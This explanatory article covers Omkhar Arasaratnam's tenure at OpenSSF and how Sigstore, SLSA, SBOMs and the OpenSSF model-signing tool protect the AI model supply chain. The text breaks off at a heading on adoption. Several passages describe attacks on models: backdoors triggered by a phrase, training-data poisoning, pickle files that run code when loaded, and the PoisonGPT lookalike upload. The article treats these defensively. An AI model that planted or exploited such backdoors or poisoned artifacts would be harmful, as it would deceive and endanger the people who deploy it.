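# Omkhar Arasaratnam on securing the AI and machine learning software supply chain

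## Arasaratnam's role at OpenSSF and the software practices he brought to it

Omkhar Arasaratnam is a Canadian-American computer scientist and security executive who ran the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) from May 2023 to September 2024. OpenSSF is an industry body that works to protect the software supply chain, which is everything and everyone that a finished program depends on, from code and libraries to build machines, maintainers and download sites. While he was there, it set up a working group on the security of AI and machine learning. Arasaratnam began his career in technical support at IBM in the late 1990s. In a farewell interview on OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), he recalled that IBM wanted Linux to run well on its PowerPC processors and that he had spare time. He became the maintainer of the PowerPC edition of Gentoo, a version of Linux.

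He then worked in security for about two decades, much of that time at banks. He led security organisations at TD Bank Group, Deutsche Bank, Credit Suisse and JPMorgan Chase, and was Director of Engineering for Regulated Cloud at Google, according to SC Media's *Omkhar Arasaratnam*. He joined OpenSSF as General Manager on 1 May 2023, succeeding Brian Behlendorf, who stayed on as Chief Technology Officer (OpenSSF, 2023). Steve Fernandez later succeeded Arasaratnam. The Wikipedia article *Omkhar Arasaratnam* says he moved to LinkedIn in October 2024. He is LinkedIn's first Distinguished Engineer for Information Security and returned from management to engineering to take the role, according to the notice for ELC's *Fireside Chat with Omkhar Arasaratnam, LinkedIn's Distinguished Engineer for InfoSec*.

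### What a General Manager of OpenSSF decides

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that houses many open-source projects, has hosted OpenSSF since 2020. Its founding members included GitHub, Google, IBM, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. OpenSSF's work became urgent in December 2021 with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component called log4j. According to OpenSSF's *Secure Open Source Software Vision Brief 2023* (2023), many organisations only then realised how much they depended on open-source code. Arasaratnam liked to express this dependence in money. Citing a Harvard Business School study, he said in his farewell interview that the world spends just over $4 billion producing open-source software and gets about $8.8 trillion of value from it.

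Arasaratnam had less authority than his title of General Manager suggests. OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) gives the budget and overall management to a Governing Board, on which every Premier Member has a representative. A Technical Advisory Council of nine sets the technical vision and approves the charters of new groups; active contributors elect six of its members and the board appoints three. Each project's maintainers run it as they see fit, regardless of what their employers pay in membership fees. The charter refers to staff but does not mention a General Manager.

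Arasaratnam could set a direction, find money and bring people together, but he could not create a working group alone or order a project to support AI models. In an interview with the Linux Foundation shortly after he started, he described himself as accountable for the incentives and the roadmap. In 2024, he told OpenSSF that his first aim had been to make board meetings boring, by which he meant that members should trust the staff to do the right thing between meetings. He was proudest of a system of quarterly grants for technical projects, which he worked out with the board and the council. Much of the rest of his work was helping cryptographers and officials understand each other. His example was the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, whose early drafts raised fears that volunteer maintainers would be liable for defects in code they gave away.

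Arasaratnam did not design the tools that OpenSSF later applied to AI. Sigstore, a free system for signing software, had its general release in October 2022. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), a graded standard for protecting how software is made, reached version 1.0 on 19 April 2023, twelve days before his first day. He brought a view of how security should feel to the person using it. He told the Linux Foundation that developers should find the insecure path difficult or impossible to take, and that the secure one "should just work". Sigstore fits that description well.

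### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A small, hypothetical JavaScript package called datefmt turns dates into readable text. One developer keeps its source code on GitHub. A build machine packs the code into a single compressed file, version 1.4, and uploads it to npm, the public registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. A bank's programmers install it from there. They have never met the developer, and someone could have altered the code on any of several computers that the bank does not control.

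The simplest protection is a hash, or digest, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one letter of datefmt produces a completely different digest. If the bank knows the right digest, it can detect any alteration to the file. But if it gets the digest from the same website as the file, an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the digest too.

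A signature closes that gap. The developer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. A signing program combines the private key with the digest, and anyone who has the public key can confirm that its owner approved that specific digest. The signature is not evidence that the code is good, because a careless or dishonest developer can sign a dangerous file.

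An artifact is any file or set of files that somebody produces and passes on. Its provenance is a record of where it came from, what it was made from and how it was made. For datefmt 1.4, the provenance would list the exact revision of the source code, the build machine and the build process. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, and signed provenance is the most familiar kind.

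SLSA's *Software attestations* sets out a fixed structure for attestations. The outer layer is an envelope with a signature that identifies who is making the claim. Inside is a statement made up of a subject, which is the artifact, and a predicate, which is the claim about it. SLSA recommends the format of in-toto, a separate open-source project. In in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the subject contains the artifact's name and digest, and another field gives the type of predicate. The digest stops anyone from taking a favorable statement about datefmt 1.4 and attaching it to another file. The predicate can hold a build record or the result of a test or security scan, so the artifact does not have to be a program.

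### Signing with Sigstore

Digital signatures are decades old, but many open-source developers never used them because keys are a nuisance to manage. Sigstore lists the difficulties with keys. A user who finds a public key has to work out whether it belongs to the developer. The developer has to guard the private key for years without losing it. If a thief steals it, the developer must persuade every user to switch to a new key, while the thief can send them the same request.

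Sigstore's answer is to use a key once and throw it away. Developers already have accounts with GitHub, Google or Microsoft, and the system ties the signature to that login. Sigstore calls this "keyless" signing, though there is a key for a few moments. For datefmt it goes like this:

1. The signing program on the developer's computer creates a new pair of keys in memory.
2. The developer logs in to GitHub, say, which issues an identity token: a short message confirming who has just logged in. A build machine can do this without a person, and its token then identifies the automated job.
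3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that binds the key to the developer's identity. It is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
4. The program signs datefmt with the private key and then destroys the key.
5. The program sends the file's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or delete old ones. Rekor adds the time.

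To verify the file, the bank's programmers use software that checks the signature against it with the public key in the certificate. The software also confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate and that the log contains the entry. The timestamp shows that the file was signed within the certificate's 10-minute lifetime, so it doesn't matter that the certificate has since expired. Finally, the software compares the identity in the certificate with the one the bank expects. This check is the easiest to get wrong, and without it the bank learns very little from a signature, because anyone with an email address can obtain a valid one from Sigstore.

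The scheme moves trust around without removing it. A thief who takes over the developer's GitHub account can get a genuine certificate, and Fulcio cannot distinguish the thief from the developer. Every certificate goes into a dedicated public log, and Sigstore clients must reject any that are missing from it, but the log exposes a theft only if somebody checks it. Sigstore's *Security model* states that Fulcio does not monitor the log on users' behalf, and that misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services might go unnoticed if no third party monitors it. The project's guide to keyless signing assumes that signers will watch for their own names, which seems optimistic for a volunteer with one small package.

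Developers still adopted it. By the summer of 2023, according to OpenSSF, the log held more than 32 million entries from over 17,000 open-source projects, including the main version of Python.

### The SLSA build levels

If the signature on datefmt is valid and the identity is right, the bank knows who approved the file. It does not know whether the file matches the source code on GitHub, which people can read and review. SLSA covers the steps from source code to file. SLSA (2025) released the current version, 1.2, in November of that year, and SLSA's *Build* defines four levels for how a package is made.

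| Level | What datefmt needs | What the level adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A consistent build process and a provenance record, which may be incomplete or unsigned | Catches honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong revision; a forger gets past it with no trouble |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service that writes and signs the provenance itself | Exposes tampering after the build |
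| Build L3 | A hardened build service that isolates each run and keeps the signing secrets away from the project's own build steps | Resists tampering during the build |

L2 and L3 differ more than the table suggests. At L2 a forger has to mount a deliberate attack, but according to the standard "this may be easy to perform". For instance, a malicious instruction in datefmt's build script might reach the secret that the build service uses to sign its records. At L3 the attacker would have to find and exploit a flaw in the service itself, which the standard describes as beyond most adversaries.

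Two attacks on ordinary software show what each SLSA level is for. In the Codecov case, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the real one. According to SLSA, provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build. The SolarWinds attackers planted an implant on the build platform itself, which added malicious code during each build. Only the hardening at the upper levels addresses that kind of attack.

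A one-person project can reach L2. In spring 2023, GitHub began letting npm maintainers generate L2 provenance and upload it with their packages, with Sigstore supplying the signatures, as SLSA reported at the time. The datefmt developer would need to change some settings but not build any infrastructure.

A package can have a high build level and still be terrible. If the developer writes a password stealer into the source code, an L3 service will build it as written and record the build accurately. SLSA is not designed to stop producers who intend harm or to measure code quality. A package's level also doesn't cover the libraries it uses, so each of them needs its own check. Version 1.2 helps a little with harmful producers by adding a Source Track, a separate set of levels for how a project writes, reviews and stores its code. Tracks for dependencies and the build environment are in development.

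### What an SBOM lists

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components in a piece of software. The present baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 29 July 2026 with partner agencies in more than a dozen other countries. The list gives each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash, and at least one identifier that a computer can look up in a database of known flaws. It also records which components depend on which others. Further fields record who compiled the list, with what tool, when, and at what stage of the software's life, along with their signature. Whoever compiles the list should state in it what they do not know.

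If datefmt relies on a time-zone library, its SBOM names that library and whatever the library relies on in turn. When somebody finds a flaw in the library, a bank with SBOMs for all its software can search them for the library's name, whereas many companies had to hunt for the affected software after Log4Shell. The hash and licence fields are new since the 2021 edition, and the hash matters most here because it ties an entry to one exact file.

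An SBOM on its own is only a claim. SLSA compares an SBOM to the label on a food packet, and its own rules to the hygiene standards and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable. The CISA guidance applies to AI software as to any other, but doesn't cover any extra entries an AI system may need.

### Where a model differs from a package

Some of the differences come from size. A model is usually a folder of files: the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour), scripts that prepare the input, a table for splitting text into pieces, and settings. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that the weights often run to tens of gigabytes, and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face advised users to split them into chunks of about 20 gigabytes. Signing the folder as one block means signing all of it again after a small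 change to one file, but signing each file separately lets someone combine properly signed files that were never meant to go together. Engineers can solve such problems, and the signing format that OpenSSF published for models in 2025 addresses them.

The weights themselves are a harder problem. SLSA's designers advise people to trust code and not individuals, because "Code is static and analyzable." SLSA depends on this. The bank can use provenance to trace the file on npm back to its source code, where a competent reviewer can find the line that steals passwords. Weights are static too, but they are millions or billions of numbers that produce behaviour only in combination, so reading them does not show whether the model is malicious. Someone can train a model to behave well until it meets a particular phrase, and its file will look like any other. Testers will miss the fault unless they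 happen to try that phrase. A model's provenance leads back to a training run and a dataset, which may be too large for anyone to read.

Opening a model file can also run malicious code. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. An attacker can add one that downloads and runs a program as the file loads. PyTorch, one of the main toolkits for building models, used pickle for years as its normal way of saving them, and only in January 2025 did its loader begin to reject unfamiliar instructions by default. Hugging Face developed an alternative, safetensors, which stores a short index followed by plain numbers and cannot contain instructions. This protects the computer when the file is loaded, but a model that somebody has trained to misbehave will still do so when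 saved in safetensors.

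## 2023 to 2024: the working group and Arasaratnam's remarks on AI models

Fifteen people, most of them from technology companies, held OpenSSF's first call on AI and machine learning security on 19 May 2023. Arasaratnam had been General Manager for less than three weeks. Nigel Brown of Stacklok, a security start-up, chaired the call. The minutes are in the same public repository as the *Technical Charter for Open Source Security Foundation AI/ML Security Working Group* (2024). They show that participants raised far more topics than the group could handle, including poisoned models, attackers using AI to pose as open-source contributors, insecure AI-written code and the copyright status of that code.

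David A. Wheeler of the Linux Foundation tried to sort the list. He separated helping programmers use AI to write secure code from the much bigger job of building AI systems that are themselves secure, which he described as a generally unsolved research topic. Michael Scovetta of Microsoft wanted the group to take on the bigger job anyway. Wheeler saw more hope in a narrower part of it, choosing and processing training data to counter data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data to make the resulting model misbehave. Mihai Maruseac, a security engineer at Google, said he had already experimented with adding AI training to SLSA.

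### Approval, leadership and aims

The group needed approval from OpenSSF's Technical Advisory Council, which hesitated. In July, council members thought the group was not different enough from a machine learning security committee that the Linux Foundation already had in another of its branches, LF AI & Data. Someone wrote in the minutes of 5 July that "we're losing ground on vulnerabilities every single, sunny, bureaucratic day." In August, a participant asked whether anyone had ever signed a machine learning model, and the minutes record no example.

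The council approved the working group on 5 September 2023, with Brown still as chair. Members then voted twice for new leaders because the organisers had accidentally run two ballots at once the first time. The winners, announced on 11 October, were Maruseac and Jay White, a security program manager at Microsoft. Arasaratnam is not on any of the 2023 attendance lists. Brian Behlendorf, his predecessor, attended several of the early meetings and handled the first talks with LF AI & Data. Arasaratnam later publicised the group, but other people founded and ran it.

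The group adopted its charter on 4 March 2024. Its members were to study the security problems of the open-source datasets, models and code that go into AI systems, and to work out what controls would help. They also wanted to be a central source of advice on using AI securely and on using AI to make other software more secure. Anyone could join, and each member had one vote. The repository lists more than a dozen topics, including model provenance, AI agents that trick people, and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads.

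A group of volunteers meeting every other week could not cover all that. According to Maruseac and White (2024), in *Spotlight on the OpenSSF AI/ML Working Group*, members saw how many topics there were while helping to answer a request for information from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They decided to pick work that would improve security significantly in a reasonable time. After people from Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI security company HiddenLayer gave a presentation on signing models with Sigstore, the group voted unanimously to set up a subgroup for it. The group chose the problem it knew how to solve, but signing a model does not make the model itself able to withstand real attacks. The same post reported the group's conclusion that practical research into AI that can withstand them urgently needed funding.

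### Google's comparison of training with a software build

Google had argued for signing models in an October 2023 post on its security blog. It reasoned that people who download a free model, like people who download a free program, need to know who published it, what went into it, and whether anyone could have replaced it afterwards. Inspecting the model will not answer these questions, as OpenSSF was still telling listeners in July 2026.

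Google treated a training run as a build, since both turn input data into output data. Training data then counts as a dependency, like a library that a program uses. If the comparison holds, the tools that protect datefmt, the hypothetical date-formatting package, can protect a model too.

In Google's account, signing and SLSA serve different purposes. A signature made right after training lets users confirm that they have the exact model the trainer uploaded, even if someone has broken into the model hub or the hub's owner has swapped the file. Google's example was PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which researchers edited an open model to state a falsehood and uploaded it under a name very similar to the original maker's. Google said that with signatures, such a model would either fail verification or be traceable to the culprit. Tracing it depends on someone noticing that the signature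 comes from the wrong account.

SLSA provenance was meant to deal with attacks that happen before signing, such as a break-in at the source code repository or tampering during training. Google also hoped the record would help users spot a model that had too little training or bad data. Google described a more modest use too. If someone found a flaw in a machine learning toolkit, users could look up which models were trained with it and retrain only those. The comparison works best here because the toolkit is ordinary software with a name and a version.

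It works less well for repeatability. With some care, developers can make two builds of the same source code produce identical files. An outsider can then rebuild datefmt 1.4 and compare the digests, without having to trust the original build machine. Training runs are rarely this repeatable, because engineers usually start from random weights and shuffle the data, and chips that do thousands of sums in parallel may round them slightly differently each time. Even if engineers control all of this, hardly anyone will repeat a training run that cost millions of dollars just to check a digest. SLSA does not require repeatable builds, so a training run can still qualify, but users then have to trust the training platform's own record because repeating the run to check it is impractical.

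Training data is a bigger difficulty because it is large and untidy. A software library has a version number and a maintainer, but a training set may contain billions of web pages that a program collected over months, and many of those pages will since have changed or disappeared. A digest can identify the exact collection if somebody has kept a copy, but it does not show that the contents are clean. Google Cloud, summarising a paper by Google staff, described datasets as a new class of dependency and said the tools for storing and changing them are less mature than those for code. A poisoned model is also harder to repair than a flawed library. The library's maintainer changes a few lines and everyone rebuilds, but if a few thousand training documents are poisoned, there is no corresponding line in the weights to delete, and the trainer may have to start again.

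Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller set of examples, usually for a particular job, makes a model's origins even harder to trace. For example, a laboratory might publish a general model, a second company might fine-tune it on customer-service conversations, and a hobbyist might compress the result to run on cheaper machines. The bank that used datefmt then downloads the compressed version. Under Google's scheme these are three builds, and the second and third each have the previous model as a dependency. The hobbyist may have a perfect record of the compression and know nothing about the laboratory's data. As with software packages, a good SLSA level for the last build does not cover the earlier ones, and a single participant without records leaves a gap in the model's history.

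Google was aware of some of this. It wrote that SLSA needed no special extensions for machine learning, but said in the same paragraph that describing datasets and pretrained models would take more work. The ready-made build services it recommended suited only training that did not need specialised AI chips, which ruled out nearly all the large language models that people were worried about at the time. The code Google released had experimental provenance for smaller models only. At the working group's meeting in late November 2023, members were still looking for companies to help them agree on what a model's provenance must contain, what it should contain, and how to compute the digest.

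### Arasaratnam's statements from October 2023 to August 2024

Arasaratnam made his first traceable public statement on AI policy after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order required developers of the most powerful AI systems to report their work and their security measures to the government. In a statement published by OpenSSF, Arasaratnam supported the order as a framework that "fosters innovation in AI" while ensuring secure and equitable results. His one example was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA to build AI systems that find and fix flaws in software.

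The OpenSSF article that includes his statement recommends SLSA, Sigstore and SBOMs, but does not quote him on them. It discusses the open-source software that AI systems run on, and does not propose signing a model or recording what went into one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duties that OpenSSF had hoped to help with.

When OpenSSF then asked him for predictions for 2024, he said he expected companies to stop seeing SBOMs as a box to tick and start wanting them, as car buyers want airbags. He thought large technology companies already had them and the rest of the Fortune 500 would begin to catch up. He also predicted that language models would start to fix common coding errors in bulk, removing whole classes of flaw, and might translate old programs into languages that prevent memory errors. People are bad at such large conversions and often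 introduce new bugs. These predictions were about using AI to secure software. He did not suggest that a model should have its own SBOM, although the working group had heard at its first meeting that the two main SBOM formats were adding information about AI.

SiliconANGLE's *Enhancing open-source security* (2024) covers his interview at the KubeCon conference in March 2024. He asked how OpenSSF could help developers who are not security experts make sure their code is secure and has good provenance. He recommended Scorecard, an OpenSSF tool that checks a project for good practices such as two-factor login. The write-up does not mention AI models.

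He said more about AI at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, in an interview that appeared the next month as Security Boulevard's *Talking DSPM*. "AI is not going to solve everything," he told Mohit Tiwari, and people were beginning to learn where it was useful. His main worry was access. An employee without permission to see a colleague's salary should not be able to get it from an AI assistant that can read the company's internal files. He said the security industry had failed by separating who someone is from what data they may see. He was also enthusiastic about the DARPA contest, whose winners were to release their systems as open source through OpenSSF.

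The part of the interview most relevant to model provenance is about Arasaratnam's time at JPMorgan Chase, where he worked on tracking data across a company of about 300,000 people. The usual labels did not work, because when his team asked rooms full of colleagues whether a Social Security number was "confidential" or "highly confidential", they split about evenly. The team instead had engineers label each piece of data in their code by type, such as a first name or an address, and the build process automatically compiled a catalogue. Separate rules then determined which combinations counted as personal data under a given law. The bank cared most about the data behind a trade or a loan, and about being able to trace its origin.

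Anyone trying to document a training set faces much the same task, though Arasaratnam did not make that connection in the interview. His bank controlled the programs that produced the data, an advantage that the trainers of large models often lack.

### CoSAI and its division of work with OpenSSF

In July 2024 a group of technology firms launched another AI security effort alongside OpenSSF's, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), under OASIS Open, a body that develops technical standards. In its charter, CoSAI (2024) described AI security as a patchwork of inconsistent guidelines that even experienced organisations struggled to apply. It planned to produce shared methods and free tools. Its scope covered model theft, poisoned training data and prompt injection, but not misinformation, bias or other questions about the content models produce.

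CoSAI began with three strands of work: the software supply chain for AI, preparing defenders for attackers who use AI, and the governance of AI risk inside companies. The supply-chain strand overlapped heavily with OpenSSF's work. Its members proposed extending SLSA provenance to models, so that users could find out who trained a model, whether the training was secure and auditable, and whether anyone had tampered with the model since. They also wanted to use cryptography to prove these facts through the popular model hubs.

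CoSAI promised to work with OpenSSF and similar groups to avoid duplication, and left the details to the people doing the work. According to the working group's planning document, CoSAI concentrates on adoption by businesses in general, and OpenSSF on open-source software. White and Maruseac led the OpenSSF group and also took part in CoSAI's supply-chain work, and White sat on CoSAI's governing board. Their overlapping roles probably did more to keep the two projects coordinated than the charters did.

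### The podcast of 10 September 2024

Arasaratnam's fullest public discussion of model provenance is an episode of *What's in the SOSS?* that OpenSSF published on 10 September 2024, in his last month there. He hosted the episode, and his guests, who made the technical claims, were Maruseac, White and David LaBianca, a security engineering director at Google who sat on CoSAI's governing board.

He opened by asking about CoSAI's goals and "why did we need another forum?" His own organisation's working group was barely a year old. LaBianca answered that since ChatGPT appeared, companies had been asking CoSAI's founders how to use AI securely and avoid mistakes the founders had already made. He said several groups, including OpenSSF, did good work on particular parts of the problem, but "the glue" was missing, by which he meant guidance for a chief technology officer who has to combine all the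 parts and connect AI systems to older ones. White said the idea had excited him when LaBianca first described it, because he and Maruseac had always wanted their group to reach into other communities.

Arasaratnam then asked how this related to OpenSSF's own work. White said the group had started with data and models, and the signing subgroup already had working code. Maruseac described two projects, one to sign models and one to record their supply chain in the style of SLSA. Both need a digest to identify the model. Computing the digest of a large model as a single block is slow, so the group was looking for a faster method that signatures, provenance records and any later statements about the model could share.

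Arasaratnam then asked his best question of the episode. Hashing could help to prove provenance, he said, "but what does that solve?" He wanted Maruseac to explain why anyone would want provenance for a model and what it would let them reason about. His wording blurred the difference between hashing and provenance, since a digest only identifies a file, and somebody has to attach a trustworthy record to it to show where the file came from. But many listeners would have had the same question, and it was useful to have someone ask it after a year of discussion about formats.

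Maruseac's first answer was tampering. A company can check that the model it is about to use is the one that came out of training. He said that attackers had already broken into model hubs, and that this check would catch a changed model before anyone loaded it. That matters because loading a model can be enough to run an attacker's code, as with pickle files. His answer is strong because the check requires no knowledge of what the weights do, only a trustworthy signature from the right person and a matching digest.

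His other answer was to trace a model back to the original trained model and its training datasets. Developers seldom put a model into a product straight after its first training run. They fine-tune it, combine it with other models, or quantize it, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers to save memory. At the time, many were also converting models from pickle to safetensors. Maruseac wanted a record of every such step, so that the provenance would show whether an attacker had compromised the environment at any point.

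That last claim is too strong as he put it. If an attacker secretly replaces the customer-service conversations with poisoned ones before the second company in the earlier example fine-tunes its model, the training platform will accurately record and sign the digest of the poisoned data. The bank can't detect the swap from that record unless it knows which digest to expect. Records are more useful after somebody has found the poisoning by other means, because the bank can then check whether its model descends from the bad data, which could save weeks of investigation.

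OpenSSF (2025) released its specification for signing models in June 2025, but tracing took longer. In an abstract for SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing, speakers building on the signing project still asked their audience to imagine being able to query which datasets had gone into a model. CoSAI's guide *Signing ML Artifacts* points readers to OpenSSF's tool and leaves signed provenance to future releases.

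Arasaratnam asked LaBianca where else the two organisations might work together. LaBianca replied that no chief technology officer is really looking for a provenance statement. He said executives want a claim that they can make publicly and support, and that it has to cover the whole application, including the model, the fine-tuning and the prompts.

The bank's provenance record might contain the model's digest, the name of the company that fine-tuned it and a list of datasets. But a regulator would ask about other things, such as whether the bank had permission to use the training data in Europe. The record would show this only if it also listed where each dataset could lawfully be used. LaBianca gave almost exactly this example. He suggested that CoSAI could find out what people in business would want a provenance record to contain, and then work with OpenSSF on whether and how to include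 it.

His point is persuasive, but it means more work for everyone. Somebody has to find out and vouch for the information in each extra field, and a signature can be valid even when the statement about geography it covers is false. Arasaratnam's method at JPMorgan Chase suggests one approach, which is to record plain facts about the data and keep the legal conclusions in separate rules that can change when the law does. He did not mention that method in his reply. He said such collaboration was one of the biggest benefits of open source, then moved on to his regular questions about spicy food and text editors.

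He was more definite at the end, when he asked each guest for advice to newcomers. LaBianca told them to deal with ordinary security before worrying about the newer threats to AI. They should keep intruders off their machines, control which systems can connect to each other, and know what data they have. Arasaratnam said he completely agreed. His agreement fits what he had told Tiwari a month earlier about salaries and AI assistants, and it comes closer to a position of his own on AI security than anything he said about provenance in the episode.

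### After OpenSSF

Arasaratnam left OpenSSF later that month. The topics listed for his farewell episode, OpenSSF's *Bidding Adieu to Omkhar Arasaratnam*, include his achievements, what regulators should understand about open-source supply chains, and the challenges ahead, but not AI.

He has continued to speak at industry events while at LinkedIn. The notice for ELC's *Roundtable with Omkhar Arasaratnam, InfoSec Distinguished Engineer at LinkedIn* (2025), held in New York on 16 April 2025, advertised a discussion of how to build and run secure applications "in the age of AI". There is no published account of what he said there, and no readily available record of him speaking about AI supply chains elsewhere since he left OpenSSF.

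## 2025 to 2026: how models came to be signed

OpenSSF's working group released the first stable version of its model-signing tool on 4 April 2025, about six months after Arasaratnam left the organisation. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the project. The tool is a free Python package that can sign a model of any size, in any file format, and check the signature later. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that one team usually trains a large model and another puts it into a product. The model often passes between them through a model-sharing hub such as Kaggle or Hugging Face.

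### How the tool makes and checks a signature

Take the company in the earlier example that fine-tuned a general model on customer-service conversations. It now wants to publish the result, a folder with three files: the weights, a tokenizer (the table for splitting text into pieces) and a settings file. Signing the folder takes four steps:

1. The tool computes a digest of each file.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest, in a standard arrangement, so that the same files always give the same manifest.
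3. It signs the manifest, using Sigstore unless the company chooses another method.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in one small file, normally model.sig, which the company uploads beside the model.

Red Hat describes three layers inside model.sig. The innermost is the manifest, in the same in-toto format that software attestations use. An envelope around the manifest holds the signature. The outer layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds what a user needs to check the signature, such as the certificate and the entry in Sigstore's public log. CoSAI's guide recommends keeping the signature in a separate file because putting it inside the model would mean adapting every model format, and new formats keep appearing.

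The bank downloads the folder and model.sig, and tells the tool whose signature to expect. The tool first checks the signature on the manifest. It then recomputes the digests from the files on the bank's disk and compares them with the signed ones. Suppose an intruder at the hub has changed one byte of the weights. The digests here are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest the bank computes | Match |
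| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| weights.safetensors | 3f9a1c07 | b84e60d2 | No |
| tokenizer.json | 71c2e5ab | 71c2e5ab | Yes |
| config.json | e0584d19 | e0584d19 | Yes |

The tool rejects the whole model, even though two of the three files are fine. The bank learns which file differs, but not what changed in it or whether the cause was an attack or a bad download.

A cleverer intruder might put the new digest, b84e60d2, into the manifest so that all three rows match. But the company signed the old manifest, so its signature would not be valid for the new one. Signing the new manifest with another account would not help, because the bank has named the company as the expected signer. The tool has no default for the expected signer, and no default would make sense.

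Removing a file also breaks the match. When Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models, deleted its settings file and ran the check again, the tool reported a mismatch. A later version of the tool has an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is useful for stray notes, but a user who turns it on could let in a malicious script that the company never signed.

### Why large models need to be hashed in pieces

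SHA-256, the tool's usual hash method, processes its input in order, and each step needs the result of the one before. If the tool hashed a whole model as a single input, it could use only one processor core.

If each core could hash 0.5 gigabytes (GB) per second, hashing a 140 GB model as one block would take 280 seconds, or nearly five minutes. If the weights were in seven 20 GB files and each file had its own core, hashing would take 40 seconds. The tool can also cut files into shards, which are 1 GB by default. With 16 cores, each would hash at most nine of the 140 shards, at two seconds a shard, so the work would take 18 seconds.

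The last figure assumes the disk can supply 8 GB per second. If the model is on network storage that delivers 1 GB per second, hashing takes at least 140 seconds no matter how many cores the machine has. The saving still matters because Maruseac and colleagues want users to check a model every time they use it. People tend to switch off a check that adds five minutes to each start.

Separate digests also let users check only the files they need, according to CoSAI's guide. For example, a hub may offer the same model in both safetensors and pickle, and a user who needs only the safetensors files can skip the rest.

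### Versions of the tool and the OMS format

Sigstore's *Releases*, the project's list of changes, records a bug in version 1.0: the command-line program could report success and return the exit code for success after a check had failed. If the bank's deployment script had relied on that code, it would have loaded the altered weights. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. It also restored support for checking signatures in an experimental format from before 1.0, because some companies already had them in production.

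Partly because of those older signatures, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) published the signature format as a separate standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), on 25 June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast, Maruseac, who was moving from Google to OpenAI, explained that the developers had tried several formats before settling on one for version 1.0, that early adopters who had picked another ran into trouble, and that a written standard would make it easier to keep later versions compatible.

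His other reason was that the tool existed only in Python. People who package models in containers often prefer the programming language Go, and those who need speed may want C++ or Rust. With a separate standard and shared tests, they can write their own tools and still read each other's signatures. In February 2026 a contributor presented a Go version that could do this.

Version 1.1 of the Python tool, released in October 2025, added support for hardware security devices, private copies of Sigstore, and BLAKE3, a newer hash method that can divide its work among cores. Version 1.1.1 followed on 10 October because signing through the library with the default settings had stopped working. The package page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still lists the development status as "Alpha", although the software's makers had called it stable six months earlier.

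In July 2026 Maruseac said that version 1.2 would come "soon", with features from outside contributors. Version 2.0 had no release date, pending agreement on a new file format that can hold many claims about one model.

### Which keys the tool accepts

OMS lets signers use different kinds of key. The manifest and the hashing are the same for each kind, but the kinds differ in who looks after the private key and how a user finds out whose it is.

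| Method | What the signer must protect | How a user identifies the signer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sigstore | A login account | A short-lived certificate names the account, and a public log records the signing |
| Bare key | A private key | The user must get the public key from a source they trust |
| Self-signed certificate | A private key | The certificate contains a name, but only the signer vouches for it |
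| Certificate from an authority | A private key | A company's own authority or a public one vouches for the name |
| Hardware device | The device, which holds the private key | Through a public key or certificate, as above |

Google recommends Sigstore because it saves developers from managing keys. Its public log also helps against insiders. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a rogue employee who releases a model as if the company had signed it. Doing so would leave a log entry that the company could find.

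The group did not require Sigstore because many companies do not use it. Some already have a system for signing software and want to add models to it without changing everything else at once. Maruseac called support for the older methods a stopgap, but it may last a long time, since a bank that has spent years building its own certificate authority has little reason to give it up. Self-signed certificates are a weaker choice, and Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage them.

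All these methods depend on the cryptography behind the signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether model signatures are affected. The announcement does not show that anyone can forge a model signature today. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

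Sigstore's developers had already begun preparing to change signature algorithms. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes how the security company helped make the algorithms replaceable and tested two post-quantum ones. Those tests were in Go, whereas the model-signing tool uses Sigstore's Python library. According to OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026), published in May, each part of Sigstore still needed its own plan. Size is one difficulty, because a common post-quantum signature takes up 3,309 bytes and a present-day one about 70. The increase matters for a public log with millions of entries, but it is negligible beside 140 GB of model weights.

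### Adoption at NVIDIA and Kaggle

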